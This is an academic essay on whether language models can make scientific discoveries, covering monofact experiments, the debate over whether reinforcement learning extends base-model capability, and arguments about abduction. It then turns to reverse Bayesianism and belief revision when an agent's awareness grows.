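In the materials task, the model receives a set of chemical elements, some target properties and a crystal structure with the atoms' identities removed, and must give the exact formula. The training materials came from a November 2024 copy of a public database. The test materials were formulas that first appeared in a September 2025 copy, after both models' knowledge cutoffs. In this task, a monofact was a combination of elements found in only one training example. At each monofact rate, the researchers trained on three separate samples of 10,000 examples and then on another 4,000 with written reasoning. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, wrote the reasoning with access to the answers.

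Discoveries rose with the monofact rate. These are the shares of test materials for which gpt-oss-20b gave the right formula at least once in 16 attempts:

| Input | Rate 0 | Rate 0.5 | Rate 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With crystal structure | 21.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Without crystal structure | 13.9% | 15.3% | 20.6% |

Most of the gain came in the upper half of the range. Allowing more reasoning raised the scores without changing the trend. Training on the same examples three or five times flattened the trend, and calibration error then grew with the monofact rate, as the theory would suggest.

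The genomics task gives the model a 200-base stretch of DNA and the changes in activity that an edit caused in three types of human cell, and the model has to name the edit. A sequence counted as a monofact if no other training example overlapped it by more than 150 bases. Training used three samples of 20,000 examples followed by 4,000 with reasoning, and the test examples were held out at random from the same dataset. Discoveries again rose with the monofact rate in both models.

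The connection to the theorems is looser than these trends suggest. The theorems count statements that occur once, whereas the materials experiment counts combinations of elements. The Good-Turing estimate also assumes a random sample, but here the researchers chose the examples to reach a given rate.

The results on the later materials also differ from the theory, which predicted that more monofacts would bring both more discoveries and more falsehoods. At every monofact rate, 98 to 99% of gpt-oss-20b's answers were formulas absent from its training data, so more monofacts could hardly raise that share. Instead, a larger part of those answers was correct as the monofact rate rose, so the model made more discoveries for each falsehood. The predicted pattern did appear on held-out materials from the 2024 copy, and Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute the difference to the change in the kinds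 of material between the two copies.

To test whether the models had simply learned more chemistry from more varied examples, the researchers varied the monofact rate from 0 to 0.4 across training sets that all had 10,000 examples from the same 5,000 combinations of elements. Discoveries still rose with the rate. Models trained only on genomics did much worse on materials, and their monofact rate made no difference, so monofacts do not teach a general ability to make discoveries.

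Recovering a formula is also a much smaller step than forming a theory. One training example lists iron, manganese, oxygen, phosphorus and antimony, and the answer is MnFe₃Sb₂(PO₄)₆. The model has to work out the numbers and the grouping, but it already has the elements and the notation. In the genomics task, a 200-base sequence allows only 600 single-base substitutions, plus the possible insertions. In both tasks the model picks from answers it can already express, much as someone who can write any decimal might think of 0.5. The magnet theory, by contrast, introduces a hidden kind of object and makes predictions about every new pair of objects. A correct formula might reflect that sort of general understanding, but a good guess about one material would score the same on the test.

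### Whether reinforcement learning goes beyond the base model

A checker can also change the model that makes the proposals. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training adjusts the weights to make correct attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this training produces solutions that the original model (the base model) could not have reached, or only makes the model quicker to find solutions that the base model could already reach.

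The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving it within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

To estimate this, researchers take n samples, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k samples picked at random from the n include a correct one:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

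where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the model solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. Training has raised pass@1 from 2% to 45% but cut pass@256 from 99.4% to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report this pattern across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when k, the number of attempts per problem, was small, but the base models caught up and overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. They also found that the trained models' reasoning was already among the outputs that the base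 models were likely to produce. They conclude that current reinforcement learning methods are limited by the base model, whereas training on a stronger model's solutions can extend that limit.

Some of the successes at large k may be lucky guesses. Answers on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 uniformly random guesses would solve a problem about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. Of 25 such problems from a school-level set, the base model reasoned correctly at least once on 24 and the trained model on 23. On the AIME, the base model did so on five of the six problems the researchers could judge. Lucky guesses are less of a concern in the programming results, because guessing would almost never pass a full set of tests.

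Failure is harder to interpret, because a model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 1%. If it samples from its full range of tokens, every finite solution has some positive probability, so pass@k approaches 100% for any model as k grows. Yue and colleagues note that even choosing tokens at random would eventually work. Their experiments discarded the least likely tokens at each step, which can make a solution impossible to sample, but a different sampling setting would make it possible again. The claim that a model could not reach a solution is therefore meaningful only for a stated number of attempts and sampling method.

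There is nevertheless a good reason to expect reinforcement learning to struggle with problems that the base model hardly ever solves. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain it for a common training method called GRPO. The model makes a group of attempts, each of which earns a reward r of 1 or 0, and the method gives each attempt the score

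(r − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it scores about +2.65 and each failure scores about −0.38, so training makes the successful solution more likely. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the rewards teach the model nothing about that problem. A problem with a success rate of one in a thousand produces a group of eight failures more than 99% of the time.

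But training on one problem changes the weights the model uses for all of them. Practice on easier problems could raise the success rate on a harder one enough to produce a correct attempt, which training can then reinforce. This is one reason to expect longer and more varied training to achieve more. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, with measures to keep it from settling too early on a narrow range of answers. They report that it outperformed its base model across a wide range of attempts allowed per problem, and that it solved some problems the base model had failed every time.

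In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues found problems that the model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's reasoning for 20 of them, and then applied reinforcement learning with GRPO. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Yue and colleagues had already found that training on a teacher's solutions can extend the range of problems a model solves, so the gain doesn't show what reinforcement learning can do alone.

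Zhang, Lu and colleagues still described the question as under debate in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026). They compared a base model with its trained version on 120 AIME problems. Training raised the success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) from 10.0% to 19.3%, but with 256 attempts per problem the two models scored nearly the same, 61.6% for the base model and 61.4% for the trained one.

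They then built a hybrid that writes with the base model but uses the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differ. The hybrid switched at only about 4% of positions but recovered about 90% of the gain in pass@1. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35%. Forcing it to write "Wait" at fixed points cut its score to 4.5%, even though the trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work. The training largely added the ability to make the right choice at the right moment, which none of the simple rules they tried could imitate.

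The hybrid also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, clearly more than the trained model did. Its lead over the base model could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for that lead runs from −0.3 to 10.7 points. The trained model's choices can therefore be more useful than its own pass@256 suggests. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that reinforcement learning created solutions unavailable to the base model, because no finite number of samples reveals everything a model can generate.

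The experimental results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. After an ordinary run of training on mathematics, the base model often catches up with the trained model within a few hundred attempts. Longer or more varied training sometimes keeps the trained model ahead at every number of attempts tested. For an agent that can make only a limited number of attempts, raising a solution's probability from one in a billion to one in ten is as good as inventing it, though in Perfors's terms the solution was in the latent space all along.

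### The argument from general relativity

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that language models lack abduction, the step of inventing a hypothesis to explain a surprising observation. He grants that they are good at induction, which finds patterns in data, and are rapidly improving at deduction, which derives consequences from premises. He thinks neither induction nor deduction could have produced general relativity.

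When Einstein began work on general relativity in 1907, there was little evidence from which to induce it. Newton's theory was extremely accurate, and astronomers attributed its one known failure, a small drift in Mercury's orbit, to an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction error would have had almost no error to reduce. Einstein couldn't have deduced his axioms either, because axioms are where deduction starts. According to Zahavy, he found them by imagining physical experiences, such as falling from a roof and feeling no gravity. Zahavy concludes that language models cannot find axioms this way, because they manipulate words about falling without any such experience. He suggests giving AI systems simulated physical worlds in which they can carry out thought experiments.

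The lack of prediction error is a weaker obstacle than Zahavy suggests. He says that an AI system could plausibly notice that Newton's absolute time conflicts with the constant speed of light in Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. A scoring function could penalize contradictions between theories as well as mismatches with data. A search also doesn't need an error signal to produce a hypothesis. The magnet program proposes new laws at random and uses the data only to decide which to keep. Random edits would have no realistic chance of finding general relativity, but that is a search problem, and better proposals could make it easier.

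The argument from physical experience relies heavily on how one physicist described his own thinking. It shows that imagined experience can lead to a new theory, but not that it is the only thing that can. Zahavy allows that in mathematics the leap may start from abstract structures instead. He also says that it takes an abductive leap to solve the puzzles in ARC-AGI, a test in which the solver must work out a hidden rule from two to five examples. Language models solve many of these puzzles, so by his account they can perform at least that part of abduction.

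Zahavy's comment that AlphaEvolve optimizes within a fixed framework is harder to answer, because someone does have to choose the problem and write the scoring function. Einstein chose his own problem and decided what would count as a solution. No AlphaEvolve result is evidence for or against that ability. An experiment on general relativity would need a model that had never read about it, such as one trained only on text that predates the theory.

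*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) argues that no one can settle the dispute without a shared definition of the leap. It breaks the leap into four questions: what answer the model would give by default, when the constraints rule that answer out, whether the new answer agrees with later observations, and how successive leaps build on one another. Its experiments address the first two by testing whether a model can give up its default answer when the constraints exclude it. These tests would identify a model that could only repeat the most familiar pattern. Because the experimenter supplies the constraints, the tests don't show whether a model could have proposed them.

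### From training data to what a model can generate

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, make a broader claim. They say that a language model cannot produce valid scientific data for a task that has any one of three features:

- it requires extrapolation outside the convex hull of the training data
- it requires causal reasoning that the statistical patterns in the training data do not contain
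- it requires information from after the training data ends

The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages. For coins with biases of 0.3 and 0.6, it is the interval from 0.3 to 0.6. A network won't necessarily learn to forecast a coin correctly just because the coin's bias lies inside the hull. The ideal two-coin network never learns to forecast a fair coin correctly, even though 0.5 is between 0.3 and 0.6.

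A network can also succeed outside the hull of its training data. A sequence of 100 tosses, written as zeros and ones, is a corner of a cube in 100 dimensions. No corner of a cube is an average of other corners, so every sequence that did not occur in training is outside the hull. A network trained on a billion sequences from coins of every bias has seen almost none of the 2^100 possible sequences, but it can forecast the next toss of a new one very well. If we represented each sequence only by its share of heads, nearly all new sequences would be inside the hull. The hull of a collection of texts also depends on how we turn the texts into points, and without a reason to prefer one way, we can't use the criterion to tell which tasks are impossible.

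The support of the training distribution, meaning everything it gives a positive probability, is no better as a limit. For the two-coin network, the support includes every sequence of heads and tails, but the network still lacks the fair-coin hypothesis. A network's response to a new input depends on the rule it has learned, which the set of possible training inputs does not determine.

Kimuya and colleagues tested their claim on a short circuit in which diodes limit the voltage. They had a language model write programs to generate measurements, first from a basic description and then from the full experimental procedure, and compared the results with real measurements. The generated voltage, current and resistance obeyed Ohm's law to within about 5 × 10^−17 ohms, the size of a computer's rounding error. The real measurements deviated from it by about 0.006 ohms because each instrument adds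 its own noise. With the full procedure, the generated voltages all stayed below 0.3 volts, so they missed the range in which the diodes limit the voltage.

These serious faults are a good reason not to accept generated measurements as evidence. But any program that calculates one quantity from the other two will agree almost perfectly with Ohm's law, and a few lines of code could add separate noise to each. Kimuya and colleagues also say that the circuit has all three of their forbidden features, so we cannot tell from the failure which feature matters, or whether the cause was simply a poor program. They infer a limit on all models of this type from a task that required imitation measurements, not a hypothesis to explain measurements.

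Their third condition fails as a general limit on discovery, because some later facts follow from regularities in earlier ones, though it is true of facts nobody can know in advance, such as the result of tomorrow's coin toss. In the materials experiment, gpt-oss-20b had a knowledge cutoff of June 2024 and recovered more than a quarter of a set of formulas that entered the database after November 2024. Uzunoglu and colleagues also cite a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when one set of polynomials can undo another. The mathematician Levent Alpöge found the counterexample with the language model Claude Fable 5 and posted it in July 2026. If nobody had found it before, no training text could have contained it. It was still a much easier kind of discovery than a new theory of gravity, because people had supplied the conjecture and algebra can check the counterexample.

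## Setting probabilities after the hypothesis space grows

An agent that forms a new hypothesis has to assign it a probability. If the agent has a catch-all hypothesis, it can take that probability from the catch-all and leave its other hypotheses unchanged. Otherwise, it has to lower the probabilities of its old hypotheses, because the total cannot exceed one, and it needs a way to decide how much to lower each one.

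Reverse Bayesianism is the rule that they all lose the same proportion. If P gives the probabilities before the new hypothesis appears and P⁺ gives them afterwards, then for any two old hypotheses A and B

P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

Suppose an agent gives hypothesis A a probability of 0.6 and hypothesis B 0.4, a ratio of 1.5. The agent thinks of a third hypothesis, C, which is incompatible with both, and gives it 0.2. That leaves 0.8 for the other two, so the agent multiplies each old probability by 0.8. A now has 0.48 and B has 0.32, so the ratio is still 1.5.

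Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, explain that the rule is called reverse Bayesianism because using it to add C reverses the conditioning that would remove C. If the agent later learns that C is false, conditioning divides 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8, which restores the original 0.6 and 0.4.

The rule does not determine C's probability, so the agent has to set it in some other way. If C gets 0.01, A and B get 0.594 and 0.396. If C gets 0.9, they get 0.06 and 0.04. The ratio of A to B is 1.5 in both cases, so both satisfy the rule.

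When an agent splits a possibility instead of adding a new one, the probabilities of the parts sum to the original probability. If "rainy" had probability 0.2 before the agent thought of humidity, the probabilities of "rainy and humid" and "rainy and not humid" sum to 0.2.

### Deriving the rule from choices

Economists usually infer an agent's probabilities from its choices, and Karni and Vierø derive the rule this way in *Reverse Bayesianism* (2010, final version 2013). They start with a list of acts and a list of consequences. A state specifies which consequence each act would have, so two acts with two possible consequences give four states, and m acts with n consequences give n^m. Discovering a new consequence adds states to the existing ones, while discovering a new act splits each existing state according to the consequence that act would have.

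Karni and Vierø assume that the agent can rank all acts, where an act assigns a result to each state and a result may be a lottery ticket. At each level of awareness, the ranking obeys the standard axioms of expected utility theory. A further axiom, awareness consistency, connects the rankings before and after a discovery. If two acts are extended so that they give the same result as each other in every new state, the agent must rank the extended acts as it ranked the originals.

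For example, one bet gives the agent a 40% chance of a prize if A is true, and another gives it a 60% chance of the same prize if B is true. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, its overall chance of winning is 0.24 either way, so it is indifferent between the bets. Then it thinks of C, and both bets pay nothing if C is true. By awareness consistency the agent is still indifferent, so

0.4 × P⁺(A) = 0.6 × P⁺(B)

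and the ratio of P⁺(A) to P⁺(B) is 1.5, as before. The bets have the same result if C is true, so comparisons of this kind put no limit on C's probability. Chakravarty and colleagues quote Karni and Vierø's own statement that the theory "does not predict the probability of the new events".

The 2010 version had another axiom, that the agent's ranking of lotteries does not depend on which acts it knows about. Dominiak and Tserenjigmid showed in 2018 that the remaining axioms already imply it. Karni and Vierø also derive the rule from weaker axioms that do not assume expected utility in *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism* (2013).

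Many of the acts in this theory are imaginary, because nobody can perform an act with an arbitrary result in each state. According to Chakravarty and colleagues, Chambers and Hayashi showed in 2018 that the theory makes no definite prediction about how an agent who discovers a new consequence will then choose among the acts they can actually perform. To test the rule, an experimenter would therefore have to offer people bets on the states themselves.

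### Discoveries that rule out old possibilities

The original theory assumes that whatever was possible before a discovery remains possible after it. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø drop that assumption in *Reverse Bayesianism* (2020). In their example, an injured athlete is deciding whether to take a painkiller. Without it, he is sure he will be ready to compete next year but not next month. With it, he thinks he has a 50% chance of being ready next month, and otherwise he will be ready next year. He then discovers that the drug is highly addictive, and that if he takes it he will certainly not be ready next month and may never compete again. The discovery adds one state, in which the drug ends his career, and removes another, in which it gets him ready in a month.

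The revised theory requires probability ratios to stay the same only between states that are possible both before and after the discovery. If three hypotheses have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a discovery refutes the most likely one and adds a new one with probability 0.4, the remaining 0.6 is split between the other two in the ratio 3 to 2, giving 0.36 and 0.24. In the athlete's example, only one of the original states remains possible, so there is no ratio to preserve.

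He could reach the same final probabilities in two steps, by first adding the new state and then conditioning on the old one being false. Karni and colleagues point out that the timing can still matter. If he has to decide after the first step but before the second, he still thinks the drug might get him ready in a month, and he may take it. After both steps, taking the drug is clearly worse than not taking it.

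### Narrowing the permitted results

Chakravarty and colleagues add an assumption called act independence, which is that what one act would do is statistically independent of what the others would do. Given this assumption and the probability that each act has the newly discovered consequence, an agent can use the rule to work out all its other new probabilities.

Suppose a patient is choosing between two ointments. Each may or may not cure him, and he thinks the four combinations of outcomes are equally likely. He then learns that each ointment has a 10% chance of causing a rash instead. The table compares act independence with a case in which a single allergy causes both rashes.

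| What the ointments would do | Rashes independent | One allergy behind both |
|---|---|---|
| Neither causes a rash | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Exactly one causes a rash | 0.18 | 0 |
| Both cause a rash | 0.01 | 0.10 |

In both columns, the four original combinations split the probability in the top row equally, so both columns satisfy reverse Bayesianism. The columns differ tenfold in the probability that both ointments cause a rash, which matters to someone who plans to try one and fall back on the other. Only the middle column satisfies act independence.

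The independence assumption is reasonable for some acts but not others. Chakravarty and colleagues think it plausible that fracking's effect on groundwater is independent of whether imported gas catches fire. They contrast this with the risks of catching HIV from a shared needle and from unprotected sex, which are related because both depend on how common HIV is. For related acts, the agent also needs to know the correlations, or the joint probability that several acts have the new consequence. Even with independence, the patient had to get the 10% figure from outside the theory.

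Repeated sampling is an easier case, because the Dirichlet process gives the new category a probability and also follows reverse Bayesianism. Suppose an agent with a = 1 has drawn six red balls and three blue ones. Its probabilities for the next draw are 0.6 for red, 0.3 for blue and 0.1 for a new colour. If the next ball is green, they become 6/11 for red, 3/11 for blue, 1/11 for green and 1/11 for another new colour. Red remains twice as probable as blue, as the rule requires. Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, identifies a property of preferences that an agent's choices satisfy in such a setting exactly when the agent follows reverse Bayesianism.

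### Doubts about the prior

In his 2025 paper on confidence in the prior, Schipper shows that an agent with slight doubts about its prior can seem to break the rule while following it. The agent has several candidate priors, gives each a second-order probability, and acts on the most probable one.

Suppose one candidate gives a claim p a probability of 1/2 and another gives it 2/3, and the agent is 99% sure of the first. It therefore acts as if p has a probability of 1/2. Then it becomes aware of a further claim, q, and has to divide p into "p and q" and "p and not q". The rule permits many divisions. If the agent spreads its 99% equally over a hundred versions of the favoured prior, each has 0.99%. If it considers only one version of the other prior, that version has 1% and is now the most probable. The agent's probability for p jumps to 2/3, and the odds of p against not-p double from 1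 to 2. (The version that Schipper prints for the less favoured prior gives p a probability of 3/4, which seems to be a slip, since the rule would keep it at 2/3.)

The jump happens because the agent acts on one prior and ignores the rest. An agent that averaged over its candidates would give p a probability of about 0.502 before and after. Schipper suggests that switching priors may still suit what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative experiences, after which a person has reason to distrust the basis of her old opinions.

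### Whether people follow the rule

*Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025) tests how people revise their beliefs when something unforeseen happens. The researchers' working paper, *Reverse Bayesianism*, describes two pre-registered experiments. Participants did not systematically deviate from the reverse Bayesian rule. They also did not seem to expect an unknown event when they had no reasonable way to foresee one, so they resembled an agent without a catch-all hypothesis.

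In the later versions, Becker and colleagues report a more limited result. People followed the rule when the changed world still contained elements of the old one, but when the whole regime might have changed, they eventually gave up their old model for a completely different one. In that case they resembled Schipper's agent more than Karni and Vierø's. Individual errors in both directions could also average out to no systematic deviation from the rule. The experiments don't show whether the rule is rational, because they test only what people do.

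### When the new possibility favours an old one

Philosophers who have adopted the rule include Richard Bradley, as well as Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn in their "open-minded Bayesianism". Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that the rule isn't a general requirement of rationality. Their three counterexamples are informal, so the probabilities below are only illustrations.

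The first concerns special relativity. Nineteenth-century physicists could consider whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's motion without having considered Einstein's theory. Suppose a physicist gives "it depends" a probability of 0.9 and "it is always the same" 0.1. He then hears of relativity, which implies that the speed is always the same, and gives the theory 0.5. If he splits the other 0.5 between the two answers in the same ratio as before, "it depends" falls to 0.45 and "it is always the same" rises to 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55. The odds have gone from 9 to 1 in favour of "it depends" to 11 to 9 against it.

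In the next example, a man whose partner said she would be working late sees her enter his best friend's house. He gives an affair a probability of 0.8 and a warm friendship 0.2. Another friend then suggests that the two may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which he had not considered. If he gives the party 0.5 and assumes that people planning one are warm friends and not lovers, the probability of an affair falls to 0.4 and that of a warm friendship rises to 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, so the ratio of the first to the second falls from 4 to 2/3.

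The last example involves refinement. A filmgoer thinks that tonight's foreign film is equally likely to be a thriller or a comedy. It then occurs to her that the difficulty of the language will matter, because her French and German are poor. She considers the cinema's owner simple-minded, so she gives easy language a probability of 0.8. She also associates easy language with thrillers. If a film in easy language has a 70% chance of being a thriller and a film in difficult language has a 20% chance, her new probability for a thriller is

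0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60

The ratio of thriller to comedy has risen from 1 to 1.5 without any new film or genre to consider.

In each case, the new possibility bears on the comparison between the old ones. For relativity and the party, a formula shows how. Let c be the probability of the new possibility C, and suppose the agent keeps its old opinions on the assumption that C is false. Then

P⁺(A) = (1 − c) × P(A) + c × P⁺(A | C)

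If C is incompatible with both A and B, the final term is zero for both and their ratio stays the same, as in the example with probabilities of 0.48 and 0.32. If C supports A more than B, the ratio changes. Three rival theories in physics would fall under the first case, while their consequences, such as facts about light, fall under the second.

The formula assumes that the agent keeps its old opinions, conditional on things being as it used to think. Steele and Stefánsson call a precise version of this Awareness Rigidity and consider whether it could replace reverse Bayesianism. It fails in the cinema example, where every film has some level of language. Only the whole of the new space corresponds to "how things were before", so Awareness Rigidity would keep the probability of a thriller at 0.5. Steele and Stefánsson leave open whether it always holds for expansion.

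### Two cases with the same form

One might apply reverse Bayesianism only where the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison. Mahtani reports that Steele and Stefánsson proposed such a restriction in other work. Under their restriction, the rule applies to A and B if both are incompatible with the new possibility, or if assuming the new possibility would leave the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. Mahtani uses an example involving the singer in the shower and a coin to argue that no restriction of this kind can succeed.

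The guest in the flat gives "the landlord is singing" and "Bob is singing" a probability of 0.5 each. Bob is the only tenant he has thought of, so "a tenant is singing" also has 0.5. Then he thinks of another tenant. If "a tenant" and "Bob" must keep their ratio of 1, the other tenant gets a probability of zero. The same happens if the rule covers only incompatible claims. "The landlord" and "a tenant" must then stay equal, at 0.5 each, and "the landlord" and "Bob" must also stay equal, so Bob keeps the full 0.5 given to tenants.

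In the coin case, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence piece. You believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so you give heads, tails and lion a probability of 0.5 each. Then you learn that some ten-pence coins show Stonehenge instead.

The two cases match claim for claim. With 0.2 for the new possibility, the table gives two ways of finding the room.

| | Landlord, or heads | Bob, or lion | Other tenant, or Stonehenge |
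|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.5 | 0.5 | not considered |
| Keep columns one and two equal | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Keep column one at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

For the flat, the middle row seems right, because a second tenant makes it more likely that the singer is a tenant. For the coin, the bottom row is clearly right, because a different picture on one side does not make a fair coin land on that side more often. The restricted rule gives the middle row in both cases, because the landlord and Bob are both incompatible with the other tenant, and heads and the lion are both incompatible with Stonehenge. So it gives heads on a fair coin a probability of 0.4. The old probabilities and the logical relations are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only those can get both right.

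Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, adds an example in which only the number of possibilities changes. You assign probability 1/3 each to your friend Jan being a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. Then you learn that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. You know nothing about how common any of these views are, so you assign 1/4 to each of the four possibilities. The probability that Jan is a liberal has risen from 1/3 to 1/2, and its ratio to the probability that Jan is a conservative has risen from 1 to 2.

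This example is less persuasive than the others, because equal division depends on how finely someone divides the options. If you learned of eighteen varieties of liberal, the same reasoning would give "liberal" a probability of 18/20. Pettigrew replies that political labels have no fixed hierarchy that determines which ones are subdivisions. But that is as much a reason to distrust the new division into four as the old division into three.

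### Whether ordinary evidence explains the cases

Defenders of reverse Bayesianism can say that in the counterexamples, the agent's awareness first grows, which leaves the ratios unchanged, and the agent then learns something in the ordinary way, which changes them. *Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont 2019) formalizes this idea with an agent that expands its space and then conditions. The overall change obeys reverse Bayesianism exactly when the conditioning step has no effect.

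This works fairly well for relativity. Physicists kept their view of light when they first heard of the theory, and accepted the theory later for reasons that could count as evidence.

It works less well for the party. Suppose the man first keeps the odds of an affair over a warm friendship at 4 to 1. A party implies a warm friendship, so its probability can be at most 0.2. To raise it to 0.5, he would need evidence for the party, and all he has is his friend's remark. The remark could be evidence, since the friend may know something. In *Dynamic Awareness*, Halpern and Piermont (2020) study agents who can reason about their own and other people's awareness, and note that telling someone something can both inform them and make them aware of more. But the man could have thought of the party himself on his walk home, and it would have been just as good a reason to doubt the affair. He would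 then have nothing to condition on in the second step.

Steele and Stefánsson therefore call the extra step unmotivated. Mahtani points out a further problem for anyone who thinks the new possibility enters with probability zero, because conditioning could never raise that probability. Piermont also allows that becoming aware of something can itself provide information.

In the cinema example, a defender of the rule can say that the filmgoer was merely careless, because she already considered the owner simple-minded and should have expected a simple film. Steele and Stefánsson answer that she could not have drawn this conclusion, because she had not thought of language as a way for a film to be simple. A defender might also insist that "thriller" expresses a different proposition once she has thought about language levels. That would protect the rule from every counterexample, but it would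 leave hardly any old propositions whose ratios the rule could preserve.

The defence of reverse Bayesianism therefore succeeds only when evidence arrives with the new idea, because otherwise the second step is just a new label for the change in ratios.

### What could replace the rule

*Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos, 2024) separates an agent's response to a larger hypothesis space into two stages. In awareness revision, the agent works out which propositions in its new awareness state correspond to which old ones. In belief extension, it assigns the probabilities. A reformulated version of reverse Bayesianism can guide this second stage.

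The flat and the coin show why the order matters. Before the guest thought of another tenant, "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" were equivalent for him, so he must decide which of them takes the old 0.5 as its basis for comparison. If he chooses "Bob is singing", the ratio rule gives the middle row of the table. In the coin case, "tails" and "lion" were equivalent, and if "tails" takes the old probability, the rule gives the bottom row. Most of the difficulty is now in matching propositions rather than setting probabilities. Roussos's model leaves the matching to the agent, and he proposes that agents do it conservatively, preserving any earlier reasoning the discovery has not disturbed. He spells this out only for a special case and calls the proposal partial.

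Mahtani thinks the agent's attitude to the possibility before thinking of it settles the matter. She imagines the singer complaining about the water and revealing that there is another tenant. The guest would be mildly surprised if this were his first visit to what looks like communal housing, but astonished if he were in the small flat of close friends who tell him everything. The other tenant hadn't occurred to him in either case, so she explains the difference by saying that he already had some disposition towards the possibility, perhaps a probability that would show up in his bets if someone offered him any.

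If so, ordinary conditioning may be enough. Suppose the guest is disposed to assign probability 0.45 to the landlord, 0.45 to Bob and 0.1 to another tenant, and an unfamiliar voice is five times as likely if the singer is another tenant. Conditioning on hearing an unfamiliar voice raises "another tenant" to about 0.36 and "a tenant", which includes Bob, from 0.55 to about 0.68. Seeing a Stonehenge coin in someone's purse would make it more likely that the coin about to be tossed has Stonehenge on it. Heads would stay at 0.5, because he was never disposed to think the design relevant to whether a coin lands heads.

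This account fits people who have overlooked something familiar. Mahtani doesn't claim that it covers radically new concepts, and it would be odd to say that a physicist in 1850 was disposed to give general relativity some particular probability. The account also leaves a puzzle about someone whose probabilities change when a possibility occurs to them, with no new evidence. Mahtani describes this puzzle as a general challenge for Bayesians, since a philosopher may also change her mind when she sees how three familiar claims fit together.

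A more drastic replacement is to start again. The agent adopts the prior it would have chosen if it had known of the larger space from the beginning, then conditions it on all the evidence it has ever had. Some philosophers think that the evidence always determines a single rational set of probabilities, for instance the most evenly spread one that the evidence allows. On their view, the old probabilities never mattered. Anyone who disagrees needs some way to choose the new prior, because an agent that may choose freely can reach almost any conclusion.

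### Why the arguments for conditioning no longer agree

Pettigrew asks whether the standard arguments for conditioning can decide between these proposals. He considers three pairs of arguments, each with an accuracy version and a practical version. According to the accuracy arguments, conditioning brings an agent's probabilities as close to the truth as the agent can expect. The practical arguments concern money and include Dutch-book arguments, which show that an agent with certain probabilities or plans would accept bets that together guarantee it a loss. All six arguments support conditioning when an agent learns evidence, but they support different conclusions when its awareness grows.

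One accuracy argument, due to the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, is short enough to work through. Measure the inaccuracy of a probability q by its squared distance from the truth, which is (1 − q)² if the claim is true and q² if it is false. If an agent's old probability for the claim is p, the penalty it expects from adopting q is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

This is smallest when q = p, so without evidence the agent expects to do best by staying where it is.

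Now suppose it learns that Jan is not a conservative. Gallow's idea is that the agent should stop caring about accuracy in the possibilities that its evidence has ruled out. Only "liberal" and "centrist" still count, each with its old weight of 1/3. For "Jan is a liberal", the expected penalty becomes

(1/3)(1 − q)² + (1/3)q²

which is smallest at q = 1/2. That is also the result of conditioning.

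Next, suppose the agent learns nothing about Jan but discovers the two kinds of liberal. The agent has ruled nothing out, so the expected penalty for "liberal" is smallest if its probability stays at 1/3. Raising that probability to 1/2 would add (1/2 − 1/3)² = 1/36 to the expected penalty. The argument therefore supports what Pettigrew calls Conservatism, keeping every old probability unchanged. It does not determine how the agent should divide the 1/3 between the two kinds, because the old probabilities do not distinguish them.

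Finally, suppose the agent discovers that Jan might be a leftist, a possibility outside the original three. The agent has no old probability for "leftist", so it can't calculate an expected penalty. The argument then supports only what Pettigrew calls Anything Goes, which places no constraint on the new probabilities.

The table gives the results for all three pairs.

| What the argument asks of the agent | With new evidence | With new awareness |
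|---|---|---|
| Adopt the plan for updating with the best expected result | Condition | Anything Goes |
| Avoid a plan that is sure to do worse than some alternative | Condition | Weak Reflection Principle |
| Adopt the new probabilities with the best expected result | Condition | Conservatism for refinement, Anything Goes for expansion |

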